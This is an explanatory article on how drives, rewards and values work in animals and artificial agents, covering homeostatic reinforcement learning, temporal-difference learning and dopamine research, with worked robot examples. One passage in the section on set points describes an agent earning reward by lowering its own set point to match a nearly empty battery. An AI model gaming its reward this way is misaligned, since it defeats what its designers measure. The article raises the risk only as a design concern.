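# Motivational systems in artificial agents: how drives and values are built, and how they differ from those of animals

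## What a motivational system is in animals and in machines

A motivational system is the part of an agent that determines what the agent pursues and how strongly, while other parts work out how to get it. In an animal, it includes hunger, thirst, fear and whatever the animal has learned to seek or avoid. In an artificial agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, it may be a list of priorities, a number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase, or dispositions acquired in training. Psychologists have argued about motivation for more than a century, neuroscientists have traced parts of it to particular cells, and engineers have borrowed terms from both fields, often changing their meaning. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, still counts formalising and quantifying motivation among the significant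 challenges in designing robots.

### A robot that has to recharge

A robot carries parcels around a warehouse. Its battery runs down as it works, its motors heat up under load, and its owner benefits only if parcels arrive. One afternoon, it leaves a parcel on the shelf and drives to the charger. What made it switch from delivering parcels to recharging?

A machine's motivational system may be no more than a rule written by a programmer, such as one that sends a robot to its charger when the battery falls below 20 per cent. Behaviour-based robotics, which builds a controller from many simple behaviours running in parallel, works much like this. Yang describes obstacle avoidance and battery charging as its top priorities, and most implementations settle conflicts between behaviours by a fixed order of precedence. Such a rule is easy to write and check, but it ignores circumstances. At 21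 per cent the robot keeps working even if the charger is at the far end of the building, and at 19 per cent it abandons a parcel one metre from its destination. A second rule is needed for when the motors get hot, and a third to decide between the first two.

A more flexible design measures the agent's needs. A *need* is the gap between the present level of some internal quantity and the level the agent requires, called the *set point*. Suppose a robot's set points are 100 per cent charge and a motor temperature of 40 degrees. At 30 per cent and 65 degrees, it needs 70 points of charge and 25 degrees of cooling. Comparing these needs requires a common scale. For example, the designer can divide each by the largest gap the robot can tolerate. If those limits are 100 points and 50 degrees, the needs become 0.7 and 0.5. A *drive* is a measure like this of how far needs are from being met, and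 it pushes behaviour toward meeting them. A *built-in drive* is one that exists before the agent's own learning begins.

*Reward* is the signal that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and the *reward function* is the rule that computes it. In this sense, the reward is the number that the software computes when the parcel arrives, not the parcel or the electricity. Everyday speech and much of psychology use the word for the object itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that engineers would do better to call their quantity a reward signal, since it is more like the activity of reward neurons than like food.

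*Value* is a learned prediction of the total future reward from a situation or an action. The corridor that leads to the charger may have a high value even though the robot never receives a reward there. A *goal* is a particular state that the agent is currently acting to bring about, such as standing on the charging plate. The goal ends once the robot is there. A *preference* is a consistent tendency to choose one outcome over another. If the robot chooses the north charger over the south one nine times in ten, an observer can establish the preference without knowing the robot's internal needs or rewards.

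### Drives and incentives in psychology

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of motivation. *The dark side of emotion*, a 2015 review of research on addiction, collects several, including Donald Hebb's (stimulation that arouses a particular kind of activity) and Dalbir Bindra's (a rough label for the lasting states that make an animal begin and keep up actions toward some outcome). Clark Hull's theory, from the 1940s, influenced engineers most. In Hull's account, bodily deficits produce primary drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Drives energise behaviour, and behaviour that reduces a drive becomes more likely. A neutral stimulus that regularly precedes the reduction, such as the sound of a food hopper, becomes reinforcing itself. Singh and colleagues note that this carries over directly to machines, where the designer monitors variables such as fuel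 and temperature and feeds any reduction in drive to the learning algorithm as reward.

One part of Hull's theory carries over badly. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, recall that Hull proposed a single general drive, into which hunger, thirst and every other deficit flowed. The tendency to perform a response was the strength of the habit multiplied by this one number:

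$$E = H \times D$$

Here $H$ is the strength of the learned link between a stimulus and a response, and $D$ is the general drive. Hot motors would raise $D$ for everything the robot does. If the robot faced a shelf of parcels and had not yet learned any response to its thermometer reading, it would carry parcels more vigorously and grow hotter still. The theory also predicts that, in animals, one deficit can substitute for another or add to it. Up to a point, thirst or mild electric shock could maintain or strengthen responses that animals had learned when hungry, but beyond that point both effects collapsed.

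Experiments also cast doubt on drive reduction itself. If the reward of eating is the fall in hunger, food that goes straight to the stomach should work as well as food in the mouth. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews experiments that tested this. In some, rats with a tube into the stomach never learned to press a bar for nutrients. In others they learned, but earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories that way. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk but walked slowly to one where it would enter the stomach directly. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Taken alone, these results suggest that drive reduction is a weak reward but do not rule it out, since some of the rats did work for the infusions. The electrode studies of the 1960s are harder to reconcile with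 Hull's theory, which implies that increasing a drive should be punishing. Rats worked eagerly to switch on an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, even though the same current made them start eating, drinking or mating when they received it without working for it.

Incentive theories, which Bindra and then Frederick Toates developed in the 1970s and 1980s, resolve the paradox by proposing that hunger makes food and anything that signals food more attractive, and has little effect when neither is present. Berridge reports that rats do not eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, but a cue for food they ate while hungry can later make them eat when they are full. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) repeats Edmund Rolls's version of this point, that a hungry animal eats because it finds food rewarding and stops when sated because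 it then finds food aversive. Berridge also distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a cue or object exerts on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure of obtaining it.

The two theories suggest different designs for the warehouse robot. In a drive design, a low battery pushes the robot into activity until something reduces the need. In an incentive design, a low battery changes how strongly the charger and the corridor leading to it attract the robot, so the robot must first have some experience of chargers. Young animals seem to work more like the incentive design. Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which food-deprived rat pups sought food only if they had already eaten while hungry, and similar experiments with water and thirst.

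### Needs and values in the brain

Sensory systems in the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord continuously monitor energy, salt, water and temperature, according to the 2022 review *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds*. The best-known sensors for hunger are the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, named after a protein they release. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023) explains that ghrelin, a hormone that is high during hunger, excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin, which are low during hunger, inhibit them less than usual. When experimenters activate these neurons with light in a well-fed mouse, the mouse performs a sequence of actions that had previously been rewarded only when it was fasting.

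That looks like a drive in Hull's sense, but the cells' activity does not depend only on the present deficit. It falls when the animal sees or smells food, before any calories reach the blood. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, model this by defining need as the current deficit plus the change the animal can expect from what it perceives. Motivation starts from zero when food becomes accessible, accumulates from need over time, leaks away at some rate, and triggers behaviour when it crosses a threshold. In their simulations, need alone drove behaviour poorly and delayed the animal in getting food, as one would expect of a signal that weakens as food comes within reach. A robot driven by need alone might likewise turn back to its parcels when it sees the charger.

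Kim and colleagues recorded from AgRP neurons and from neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that have leptin receptors. When fasted mice set off toward food, and again when they touched it, AgRP activity fell and leptin-receptor neuron activity rose. When the experimenters blocked access to the food, AgRP activity rose and leptin-receptor neuron activity stayed level. These patterns matched the model, with AgRP neurons tracking need and leptin-receptor neurons tracking motivation. However, each test used only four to six mice per group, and in the simpler tests, need with its sign reversed fitted the leptin-receptor neuron activity about as well as motivation did. Only a longer task with several gains and losses in a row distinguished the two explanations.

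Researchers still dispute whether activity in the AgRP hunger cells is unpleasant, as Hull's theory requires. In one study that Berridge discusses, mice learned to avoid a flavour paired with stimulation of these cells, but in another, mice worked to switch them on.

Neuroscientists place the learning of values elsewhere, mainly in midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine and in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that receives much of that dopamine. The two parts are connected, and *Parallels and Overlap*, a 2018 review, treats the dopamine system as sensitive to disturbances of the body's balance, so the state of the stomach can affect the value of a cue.

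### Reward, value and policy in machine learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and then receives a reward and the next state. For the robot, the state includes its position, load, battery level and motor temperature, and the actions are to carry, to wait or to drive to the charger. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions in each state, which it improves as it learns. Some agents also learn a *model* that predicts how their surroundings will change next, which lets them plan.

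The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, reward measures immediate performance, value measures long-run performance, and an effective agent bases its choices on value.

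Suppose the robot's reward function gives 1 for each parcel delivered and nothing for anything else. The battery has enough charge for three more deliveries, one per step, after which the robot stops permanently. Going to the charger takes three steps, and for simplicity, assume the robot can then deliver one parcel per step forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of continuing to deliver is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, and the value of recharging is $0.9^3 / (1 - 0.9) = 7.29$. The robot therefore goes to the charger, although its reward function does not include the battery. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the values are 1.39 and about 0.04, so the robot keeps delivering until its battery runs out.

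Reinforcement learning treats a robot's battery as part of the environment, even though it is inside the robot. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, the body, and place the source of all an animal's reward signals in the internal part. They match rewards in reinforcement learning to the primary rewards that evolution has built into animals, and the value function to secondary, learned reward. They also see a close parallel between wanting, in Berridge's sense, and the slope of the value function, the direction in which predicted reward increases.

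"Value" and "value system" mean different things in different fields. For an incentive theorist, the value of food is how strongly it attracts a particular animal in its current state. A neuroscientist may use "value system" for the circuits that learn to predict reward, or for a wider set such as the "positive valence system", which Burton and Balleine take from the US National Institute of Mental Health. That system covers every process behind responses to attractive situations, including habits. In machine learning, a value is only an expected return. Roboticists such as Yang use "value system" for the whole apparatus, including needs and motivations, that a robot uses to rank its possible actions. Developers of language models usually mean something closer to principles or character when they write about a model's values.

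### Language models

A language model is a large neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next. Developers first train it on books, web pages and other documents, using an algorithm that adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. In a second stage, post-training, they turn this predictor into an assistant, largely through feedback. People or other programs judge its answers, and a learning algorithm makes answers of the approved kind more likely. The *persona selection model*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes such assistants as "grown" rather than programmed. Anthropic's *assistant axis* holds that the first stage produces a model that can simulate countless characters and the second brings one of them to the front, with a personality that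 its developers only partly determine. Nothing in this process corresponds to a battery that the system must keep charged. Reward in the technical sense comes with the feedback and shapes the model during training, but a finished model normally receives none when it answers users.

### Where the ends come from

The usual contrast is that an animal's drives come from evolution and concern its own survival, while a machine's reward comes from someone else and concerns a task. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) write that the primary goal of living beings is to survive and stay fit, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance what counts as reward. This leaves open where rewards come from, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

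The distinction between animal drives that keep a body alive and machine rewards that a designer chooses is not exact. Evolution selects for reproduction, and the drives to mate and care for young, which are as built in as hunger, can lead to an animal's death. A designer can also base a reward function on the body's needs, as Yoshida and colleagues do when they compute reward from the reduction of drives. Language models may have tendencies that nobody wrote down and no reward function specified, because their character emerges from vast amounts of text.

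A trip to the charger also doesn't show whether a robot values charge for its own sake or only as a means to something else. The parcel robot above protects its battery only as a means to more parcels, which becomes clear when the shift is about to end. With four steps left and nothing after the shift included in its calculation, carrying on is worth 2.71, while recharging leaves time for only one parcel and is worth 0.73, so the robot runs its battery flat. A second robot, whose reward function gives enough weight to being charged, leaves the parcels and goes to the charger.

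## Turning bodily needs into reward

The designer of the second robot has to decide how much reward a battery reading should produce. If the robot earned reward at every step for having a full battery, it might never leave the charger. Under *homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning*, the robot earns reward when its battery level improves. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities nearly steady. Keramati and Gutkin set out the method in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and extended it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

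### From deficits to reward

The designer first chooses the internal quantities that matter, such as charge and motor temperature, and fixes a set point for each. A drive function then combines the gaps into one number:

$$D(H_t) = \left(d_1^{\,n} + d_2^{\,n} + \dots + d_N^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

$H_t$ is the internal state at time $t$, $d_1$ to $d_N$ are the sizes of the gaps between the $N$ quantities and their set points at that time, and $n$ and $m$ are exponents that the designer chooses. An outcome that changes the internal state by $K_t$ earns a reward equal to the fall in drive:

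$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from this reward, provided the agent observes its internal levels as well as its surroundings.

Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers. Let one unit of charge be a tenth of the battery, and measure excess heat on a comparable scale. If charge is the only need, the drive is the square of the deficit. One unit of charge then earns the following rewards:

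| Charge deficit | Heat deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 5.7 |

A unit of charge gives three times as much reward at a deficit of 5 as at a deficit of 2, and overcharging a full battery reduces reward. Deprivation has a similar effect on rats. When experimenters require more lever presses for each successive portion of food, hungrier rats keep pressing for longer. Rats also keep pressing for longer when the portions are bigger.

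The last row of the table shows the effect of an irrelevant need. Hot motors reduce the reward for charging from 9 to 5.7, because the square root flattens as the total under it grows. Under Hull's single general drive, they would have increased it. Animals often behave as the newer rule predicts: thirst impairs responses for food, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The rule also gives much more reward for relieving the worst need. If the motors are five units too hot and the battery is only two units low, the reward is 8.8 for a unit of cooling and 0.3 for a unit of charge.

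Risk aversion follows from the same curve. At a deficit of 2, a certain unit of charge gives a reward of 3, while a coin toss between two units and nothing gives 4 or 0, an average of 2. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. Reward falls when the agent takes in more than it needs. At a deficit of 2, three units give no more reward than one, four give none, and five give −5. Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the deficit, so a bigger meal always gave more reward. Experimenters could distinguish between the two kinds of model by offering slightly hungry animals very large portions.

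All of this depends on choosing exponents with $n > m > 1$. If both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance, and with a single need every unit of charge earns a reward of 1 until the battery is full. If the designer swaps the exponents in the example and takes the fourth root of the summed squares, a unit earns 0.24 at a deficit of 5 and 0.41 at a deficit of 2, so charge earns more when the robot needs it less. The 2011 paper prints the condition as $m > n > 2$, which would have this effect, and the 2014 paper gives the order used here.

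### Why the reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a policy that collects the most discounted reward of this kind also keeps the discounted sum of drives as small as possible. The proof takes a few lines. Write $D_0$ for the drive at the start, $D_1$ for the drive one step later, and so on. The return is then

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

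Every drive after the first appears twice in the return, once as a loss and once, a step later, as a gain that counts for slightly less. This leaves a small penalty for every step spent away from the set point. The agent cannot change $D_0$, so it can increase its return only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives.

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the penalty disappears. The gains and losses cancel, so every path that ends at the set point earns exactly $D_0$. Suppose a robot has a charge deficit of 2. On the direct path, the deficit falls to 1 and then 0, where it stays for two more steps. On the detour, it rises to 3 before falling to 2, 1 and then 0. Both paths earn 4 in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct path earns 3.9 and the detour earns 2.66. An agent that does not discount has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour, since it can always recover the loss later. Even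 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the two paths differ by only 0.13, which makes it harder for a learning algorithm to tell which is better.

The proof concerns the best policy, which an agent may not survive long enough to learn. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with agents that began 30 units from the set point, knew nothing, and could move up or down one unit at a time. An agent choosing at random seldom takes many steps in the same direction, and whenever it returns to a level it has visited before, it has already learned that stepping outward reduces its reward. One agent never went further than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This protection depends on steps that are small and reversible. It would not save a robot that breaks down at 40 units, or one that can empty its battery in a single trip.

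### Acting before the need arises

Animals often act before they have a deficit. They eat before their energy runs low, and they shiver at a signal that predicts cold. The older form of drive reduction theory cannot explain this, because shivering at a normal temperature moves the body away from its set point.

Yoshida and colleagues simulate an animal that hears a bell shortly before the cold arrives and can shiver or not at each stage. Before learning, its temperature stays below the set point of about 35.5 degrees. After learning, it shivers when the bell rings, briefly raising its temperature above the set point, and does not shiver when there is neither bell nor cold.

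The formula for the return explains why this pays. Suppose the cold will lower the temperature by $l$ degrees for one step, and the animal can warm itself by $k$ degrees beforehand. It starts at the set point, so $D_0$ is zero. With the squared drive from the earlier example, its return is

$$-(1-\gamma)\,\left[k^2 + \gamma\,(l-k)^2\right]$$

With $l = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, doing nothing scores −1.44, warming by the full 4 degrees scores −1.6, and warming by 2 degrees scores −0.76. Warming by 2 degrees scores best because the drive is the square of the deficit, so two small deviations lower the score less than one large one. If the drive were the plain deficit, doing nothing would score slightly better than warming by any amount. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with the squared drive, the best amount approaches half the expected drop as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while at exactly 1 every amount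 scores zero.

An experiment with rats shows the same pattern. Each day, experimenters presented a distinctive cue and then injected the rats with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature fell markedly, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves at the cue. When Keramati and Gutkin gave 500 simulated agents a choice between a warming response and doing nothing, the agents learned to warm themselves too.

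Physiologists call regulation by prediction *allostasis*. In one account, an expected demand shifts the set point, and the body responds by reflex to the gap between its current state and the new set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning keeps the set point fixed and lets the agent learn the response. The theory therefore predicts that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. Keramati and Gutkin also argue that incentive theories that multiply a learned value by the current need cannot explain the rats' behaviour, because the need is still zero when the cue appears.

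Sometimes an agent has to make one need worse to meet another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which increases the deviation in temperature for a while but reduces the total deviation over time by helping the body clear an infection.

### Bodies that respond slowly

Food can take hours to change the state of the body, too long for an animal to connect the change with the action that led to it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how a food will affect the body. The reward comes at once and equals the predicted fall in drive, while the food's actual effect on the internal state comes later. On this account, saccharin is attractive because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate its energy content.

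The proposal also separates what makes an animal drink from what makes it stop. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, and they pecked more slowly as their thirst passed. In further tests, animals that received part of their water by each route stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Simulated agents behaved the same way when their reward depended on the water they tasted and their internal state depended on all the water they received.

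Legged robots have a similar problem with heat. Their joint motors warm up over many minutes, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm can link an action only to consequences that follow soon after. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, solved this by predicting the temperature each motor would eventually reach at its current effort. These predictions change within a single stride, and the reward function penalises the highest one. The trained policy spreads effort across the motors without measuring their temperatures. In a test, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carried 5 kilograms at one metre per second. It overheated and shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres with an ordinary learned policy, but walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres with the new one, until its battery ran out. On that longer walk, its hottest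 motor stayed 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature.

### What artificial agents have learned

In the original method, the body doesn't change when the agent does nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that such an agent can stop acting once it reaches its set point. In their version, the internal levels drift continuously, so the agent has to keep regulating them. They also extended the proof from separate time steps to continuous time.

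In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in a simulated square containing two hidden resources. The agent's internal levels of these resources had set points of 1 and 2. It could walk, run, consume and sleep. Muscle fatigue and lack of sleep did not count toward its drive, but beyond certain limits they prevented it from moving. One neural network learned how actions changed the agent's state, and another learned to predict its future drive. At first the agent wandered and both internal levels fell below zero. By 6,000 steps it was beginning to hold the first level near its set point, and by 8,000 the second was getting close. By 14,000 steps its behaviour had settled, and it walked straight to the resources when it needed them. The experiment shows that the agent can learn to regulate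 itself, but not that it can do so safely, since an animal would have died during the early exploration.

Other simulations use more complex bodies. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained agents that issued their own motor commands. They compared several ways of computing a homeostatic reward, and a reward based on the difference in drive worked best. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, agents in later simulations learned to move their whole bodies because they needed food, even though walking itself was not rewarded. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* extends the method to Crafter, an open-ended game, where an agent acquired a variety of behaviours although its only objective was to reduce errors in its internal state.

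Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi also ran the method on a physical robot, which they described in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024). The review cites their work as evidence that homeostatic motivation is robust in real-world systems.

### Choosing quantities and set points

A robot that monitors the wrong quantity can fail while all its readings look normal. The Go2 that shut down after 19 minutes had most of its battery left, so a drive based on charge alone would have registered only a modest need. Designers should therefore start with whatever would shut the robot down first.

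A second mistake is to let a need affect behaviour when it is close to zero. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained with a penalty for overheating. The robot kept its motors below their limit while carrying 3 kilograms, but it also walked cautiously when they were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. Wan, Lin and colleagues avoided this in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) by first training an ordinary walking policy, then a second policy that corrects it according to motor temperature. With a 3-kilogram load, their robot walked for over 13 minutes, whereas the ordinary policy alone overheated the motors in about 5. A steep drive function serves a similar purpose because it penalises small deviations lightly and large ones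 heavily.

Extra rewards can shift the level that the agent defends. Suppose the designer adds a fixed bonus $T$ each time the robot takes on $K$ units of charge. With a squared drive, Keramati and Gutkin show that the robot behaves as though its set point had moved from $H^*$ to

$$H^* + \frac{T}{2K}$$

A bonus of 4 for each unit, intended to encourage docking, would make the robot aim two units above the intended level. Keramati and Gutkin use the same kind of bonus to model overeating. Their simulated agents started 50 units below the set point. With normal food they settled at the set point, but with tastier, equally nutritious food they ate more and settled above it. This partly answers an objection raised in eLife's review of the paper, that obesity and drug-taking are plainly not homeostatic. But the bonus comes from outside the drive, so the theory still needs a separate explanation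 of why some foods carry it.

The set point may also move. Keramati and Gutkin suggest a set point that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, and Yoshida and colleagues report that a later model of this kind reproduced escalating cocaine use. A moving set point is risky in an engineered agent because the drive falls whenever the gap closes. An agent that can influence its set point could earn reward by lowering it to match a nearly empty battery. A safer design ties the set point to something the agent cannot change, such as the time of day.

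Some physiologists doubt that bodies have set points. They think a stable weight is where opposing processes balance, as the level of a lake depends on what flows in and out. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can still be described by a drive function with its minimum at the balance point. The mathematics then works, but the balance point is only where the system settles, which may not be good for the animal. An engineer who copied it from observed behaviour could also copy a harmful habit.

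The method applies only where there is a quantity to regulate. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin named social rewards and novelty as the main cases it did not cover. They also noted that keeping the body stable cannot explain why parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. Researchers have since extended the framework to several learners, each with one need. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man made one agent's internal state depend on another's.

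### Need and dopamine in animals

If the brain computes reward in this way, the signals that drive learning should change with the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin point to several connections that would allow this. Orexin neurons in the lateral hypothalamus respond to hunger and excite the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. The dopamine neurons also have receptors for ghrelin, leptin and insulin, and each hormone affects them in the same direction as it affects the AgRP hunger cells. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately, long before digestion, as the theory requires if taste supplies the estimate.

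More recent experiments have traced the connection for thirst. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hsu and colleagues in which thirst recruited brief dopamine signals through the subfornical organ, a part of the brain that monitors the body's fluids. In 2022 Grove and colleagues identified a pathway that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons. They separated the effects of tasting a fluid from those of absorbing it, and found that mice could learn to prefer a fluid because it rehydrated them. This finding complicates the simplest reading of the yellow-key experiment, in which water delivered to the stomach had no rewarding effect. Taste may supply the immediate reward while later signals from the body correct the estimate.

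These findings fit homeostatic reinforcement learning, but most would also fit a simpler account in which the brain multiplies the size of a reward by the current need. The two accounts differ in what they predict when a reward exceeds the need and when needs compete. On the homeostatic account, the reward signal for a very large drink should shrink or reverse in an animal that is only slightly thirsty, and the signal for water should weaken as hunger increases.

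## Learning to predict reward

A robot rewarded for relieving its needs gets that reward only at the charger. In the corridor outside, its battery runs down a little further, so the homeostatic reward there is slightly negative. A robot that chose by immediate reward would never set off for the charger. To get there, it has to learn that the corridor has value because it leads to the charger.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe the same difficulty for a rat in a maze. A wrong turn may have no consequence until the rat meets a dead end many steps later, and the rat must then work out which choice was wrong. Engineers call this the *temporal credit assignment* problem. One solution is to wait until the end of the trip, add up the rewards and correct the value of every place along the way, but this requires remembering the whole route.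 *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, corrects each value one step later, using the value of the next place to estimate the rewards still to come.

### The error and the update

If the robot's predictions are right, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The *temporal-difference error* measures how far they are from this:

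$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$V(S_t)$ is the robot's current estimate for the state it is leaving, and $V(S_{t+1})$ is its estimate for the state it has just entered. The robot then corrects the first estimate by a fraction of the error:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*. At 1, the latest trip overrides everything the robot learned before, while a small $\alpha$ averages over many trips.

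Suppose the robot sees a green light in the corridor (the cue), reaches the charging station, and receives a reward of 10 when it docks, which ends the trip. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, let the values of the cue and the station start at 0, and ignore the small loss of charge on the way. On the first trip, the step from the cue to the station produces no error, because both values are still 0. Docking produces an error of $10 + 0 - 0 = 10$, so the station's value rises to 5. On the second trip, the step from the cue to the station produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the cue's value rises to 2.25, although the robot has never received a reward there. Docking now produces an error of $10 - 5 = 5$, and the station's value rises to 7.5.

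On the third trip, the power is off:

| Trip | Error on reaching the station | Cue's new value | Error on docking | Station's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 (no power) | 4.5 | 4.5 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

The robot expected 7.5 and got nothing, so the error is negative and the station loses half its value. The cue's value still rises on that trip because the robot updates it before it finds the fault. The cue's value falls on the fourth trip, when the step to the station produces an error of $0.9 \times 3.75 - 4.5 = -1.125$.

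If the power stays on, the station's value approaches 10, the cue's approaches 9, and the errors at both steps shrink to zero. If the light comes on rarely and without warning, it still produces an error of about 8.1, because the robot goes from expecting almost nothing to a state worth 9. Training therefore moves the error from the reward to the earliest reliable sign of it.

Psychologists had already concluded that animals learn from errors of some kind. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that a rat that has learned to expect an outcome after one cue learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, even though the outcome follows both every time. In this effect, called *blocking*, the first cue already predicts the outcome, so there is no error left to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from Kamin through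 the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which corrects predictions once per trial. Temporal-difference learning corrects them at every moment, so it can explain how an animal times its responses and how an earlier cue gains value from a later one.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Schultz and colleagues connected this algorithm to recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the dip must have depended on an internal estimate of time. Juice that came half a second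 early or late made the neurons fire again.

The burst at the juice, the burst at the light and the dip correspond to the errors of 10, 8.1 and −7.5 in the robot example. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded this way. The match with an engineering algorithm led to the theory that midbrain dopamine neurons broadcast a *reward prediction error*, which the regions that receive it use to correct their predictions. To reproduce the timing of the dip, Schultz and colleagues had to give their model a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such delays.

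### Causal experiments

Recordings cannot show whether the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this using blocking in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a light that gave no new information about the sugar. As the expected sugar arrived, they activated the rats' dopamine neurons with a laser for one second, imitating a prediction error when there should have been none. When the light later appeared alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port on the first test trial than rats stimulated between trials or rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser. The effect was brief and, averaged over three test trials, fell just short of statistical significance.

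In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water. The control rats soon lost interest, but rats that received stimulation with the water kept coming to the port. The next day, they still reached it faster than the controls, even without stimulation.

The experimenters also tested whether the laser simply made the sugar more enjoyable. They stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats' preference did not change, which suggests that it did not. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that reached the same conclusion.

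Maes and colleagues tested the most important step in the corridor example, in which value passes from one cue to an earlier one without any reward. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes how they first taught rats that a tone predicted food, then presented a light before the tone. In some rats, they silenced dopamine neurons as the light gave way to the tone, which corresponds to the point where the robot's error was 4.5 on its second trip. Those rats later sought food less in response to the light.

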